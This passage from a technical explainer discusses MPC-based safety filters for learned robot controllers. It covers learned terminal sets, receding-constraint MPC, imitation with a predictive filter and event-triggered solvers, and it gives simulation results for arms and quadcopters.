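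The assumptions are also harder to meet on real machines. For the quadcopter and the chain, Clement and colleagues checked the terminal set only at many sampled states, so the guarantee depends on the unchecked states between them. They report no results for the filtered controller with noisy measurements. The unfiltered network for the arm tolerated noise of 10 milliradians, but noise of 1 milliradian cut the success rate of MPC by 49 percentage points.

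### A learned terminal set

A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon, as short as a single step for the cart. For a nonlinear system, a neural network can learn such a set offline, so the solver has a smaller problem to solve at run time.

Here a network error can cause an accident. Suppose the learned terminal set extends 5 cm beyond the true one, and the learning controller proposes to coast at 1.15 m and 2 m/s. With N = 6, the plan coasts for one step and brakes for five, which leaves the cart 20 cm from the wall at 1 m/s. The cart needs 25 cm to stop, but the learned set contains this state, so the oracle allows the plan and the cart later hits the wall at 0.45 m/s. With N = 11, the plan itself would run into the wall, and the oracle would reject it. A longer horizon can therefore expose an error in the terminal set, but it also reduces the time saved.

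Even a learned set that lies wholly inside the true one may not be control invariant, as the usual proof requires, because from some of its states the system may have to leave the set for a few steps before it can return. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, handle this by changing the step at which a plan must reach the set. If one plan reaches it at step r, the next must reach it at step r − 1. The solver also tries to get the last state into the set, and when it succeeds, the required step moves back towards the end of the plan. The proof then requires only that the system can always return to the set within N steps.

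If that fails too, a second processor computes a longer plan that brings the system to rest. This safe stop works only if the learned set lies inside the true one and the answer arrives in time.

Lunardi and colleagues simulated a robot arm with three joints, 100 times per controller, with a target close to a joint limit. The horizon was 35 steps of 5 ms, and the learned set had a safety margin of 2 per cent:

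| Use of the learned set | Task completed | Stopped safely | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | – | 31 |
| Soft limit on the last state | 69 | – | 31 |
| Hard limit on the last state, with safe stop | 70 | 8 | 22 |
| Moving requirement, with safe stop | 77 | 18 | 5 |

Raising the margin to 10 per cent reduced the failures in the last row from 5 to 3, so the premises still did not always hold. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that these premises are hard to verify.

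The timing of the last row is also optimistic. With the hard limit, the arm can follow its old plan for 34 steps, or 170 ms, while the second processor works, so even the longest solution, which took 100 ms, arrives in time. With the moving requirement, the solution is due after a single 5 ms step, but the longest took 80 ms. The simulation treated solutions as available even when they missed this deadline, so some of the 18 safe stops might have failed on a real arm.

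### A small filter for an imitated controller

Another division is to learn the task offline and leave safety to an online solver. Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues did this for a simulated arm with two flexible links in *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*. Accurate control of such an arm needs a detailed model, because the links bend and vibrate. Their full MPC divides each link into three segments. A network learns to imitate it, and a predictive safety filter with one segment per link and a shorter horizon corrects the network's actions. The network and filter together took about an eighth of the computing time of the full MPC.

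The safety of this scheme depends on the filter's simplified model, not on how well the network imitates MPC. Mamedov and colleagues used a rule of thumb to set the margins that allow for the detail this model leaves out. The filter greatly reduced violations, but some remained when it corrected a more aggressive controller trained by reinforcement learning.

They also tested the controllers on an arm with links 10 per cent less stiff than in training. The unfiltered network broke limits twice as often, because its examples came from the stiffer arm. The full MPC, which still used the old stiffness, also broke limits a few times. Running a solver online therefore doesn't protect against an outdated model unless something updates that model.

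The filter can also run without a solver. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) use MPC offline to find safe bounds on the actions during training. At run time, their filter interpolates between certified actions, using a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change between states. The guarantee covers only states close to the training data.

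### Calling the solver only near the edge

Far from the wall, every action is safe, so the cart doesn't need to query the solver. At 2 m/s, this is true at 1.42 m or more from the wall, the switching distance for Borquez's enlarged set. If the cart starts 50 m from the wall and coasts at 2 m/s until it has to brake, it makes about 255 decisions, and only the last dozen or so need the solver. Hamilton-Jacobi filters, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also describes, use their stored safety value as a similar trigger.

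Viljoen, Shaw Cortez and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Predictive Control for Robotics*, built such a filter for a simulated quadcopter flown by a neural network. They collected the states from all successful training flights and took their convex hull as the safe set, with a separate hull to account for a cylindrical obstacle. Inside this set, the network flies unfiltered. Outside it, a solver looks for actions that lead back in. The total computing times, including the simulation itself, were:

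| Controller | Around an obstacle, 5 s flight (s) | Starting towards the obstacle, 10 s flight (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 11 | 23 (crashed) |
| Network with triggered filter | 32 | 73 |
| MPC with 30 steps of growing length | 330 | 571 |
| MPC with equal steps of 1 ms | 40,697 | 60,650 |

In the second flight, the quadcopter started at 2.25 m/s towards the obstacle, a situation outside the training data, and the filter steered it clear. But Viljoen and colleagues say that safety is not guaranteed. The solver uses only an approximation of the nearest face of each hull, and a state between safe states may be unsafe. If an unsafe state lies inside the hull, the filter never calls the solver.

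A trigger reduces total work but does not shorten the slowest query. If the solver takes 80 ms and runs in one step out of twenty, it averages 4 ms per step, but the worst case is still 80 ms. The trigger therefore has to fire early enough for the solver to finish. If the cart's solver needs a full step, the query must start while the cart could still accelerate fully for two steps and then stop. At 2 m/s, this moves the trigger's threshold from 1.42 to 1.88 m.

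Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, build this allowance into the trigger for linear systems. Their filter tracks the remaining safety margin and how far the present action differs from the one the main controller proposes. When either measure reaches its threshold, the filter starts a computation and keeps the old action until a fixed time, even if the answer is ready sooner. They set the safety threshold from a bound on how quickly the margin can shrink, so that enough margin remains when the new action takes effect. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the filter kept the spacecraft safe with fewer solver calls than one that ran at regular intervals. The proof holds only if the solver always finishes by the fixed time, so the designer still needs a bound on the longest time a query can take.
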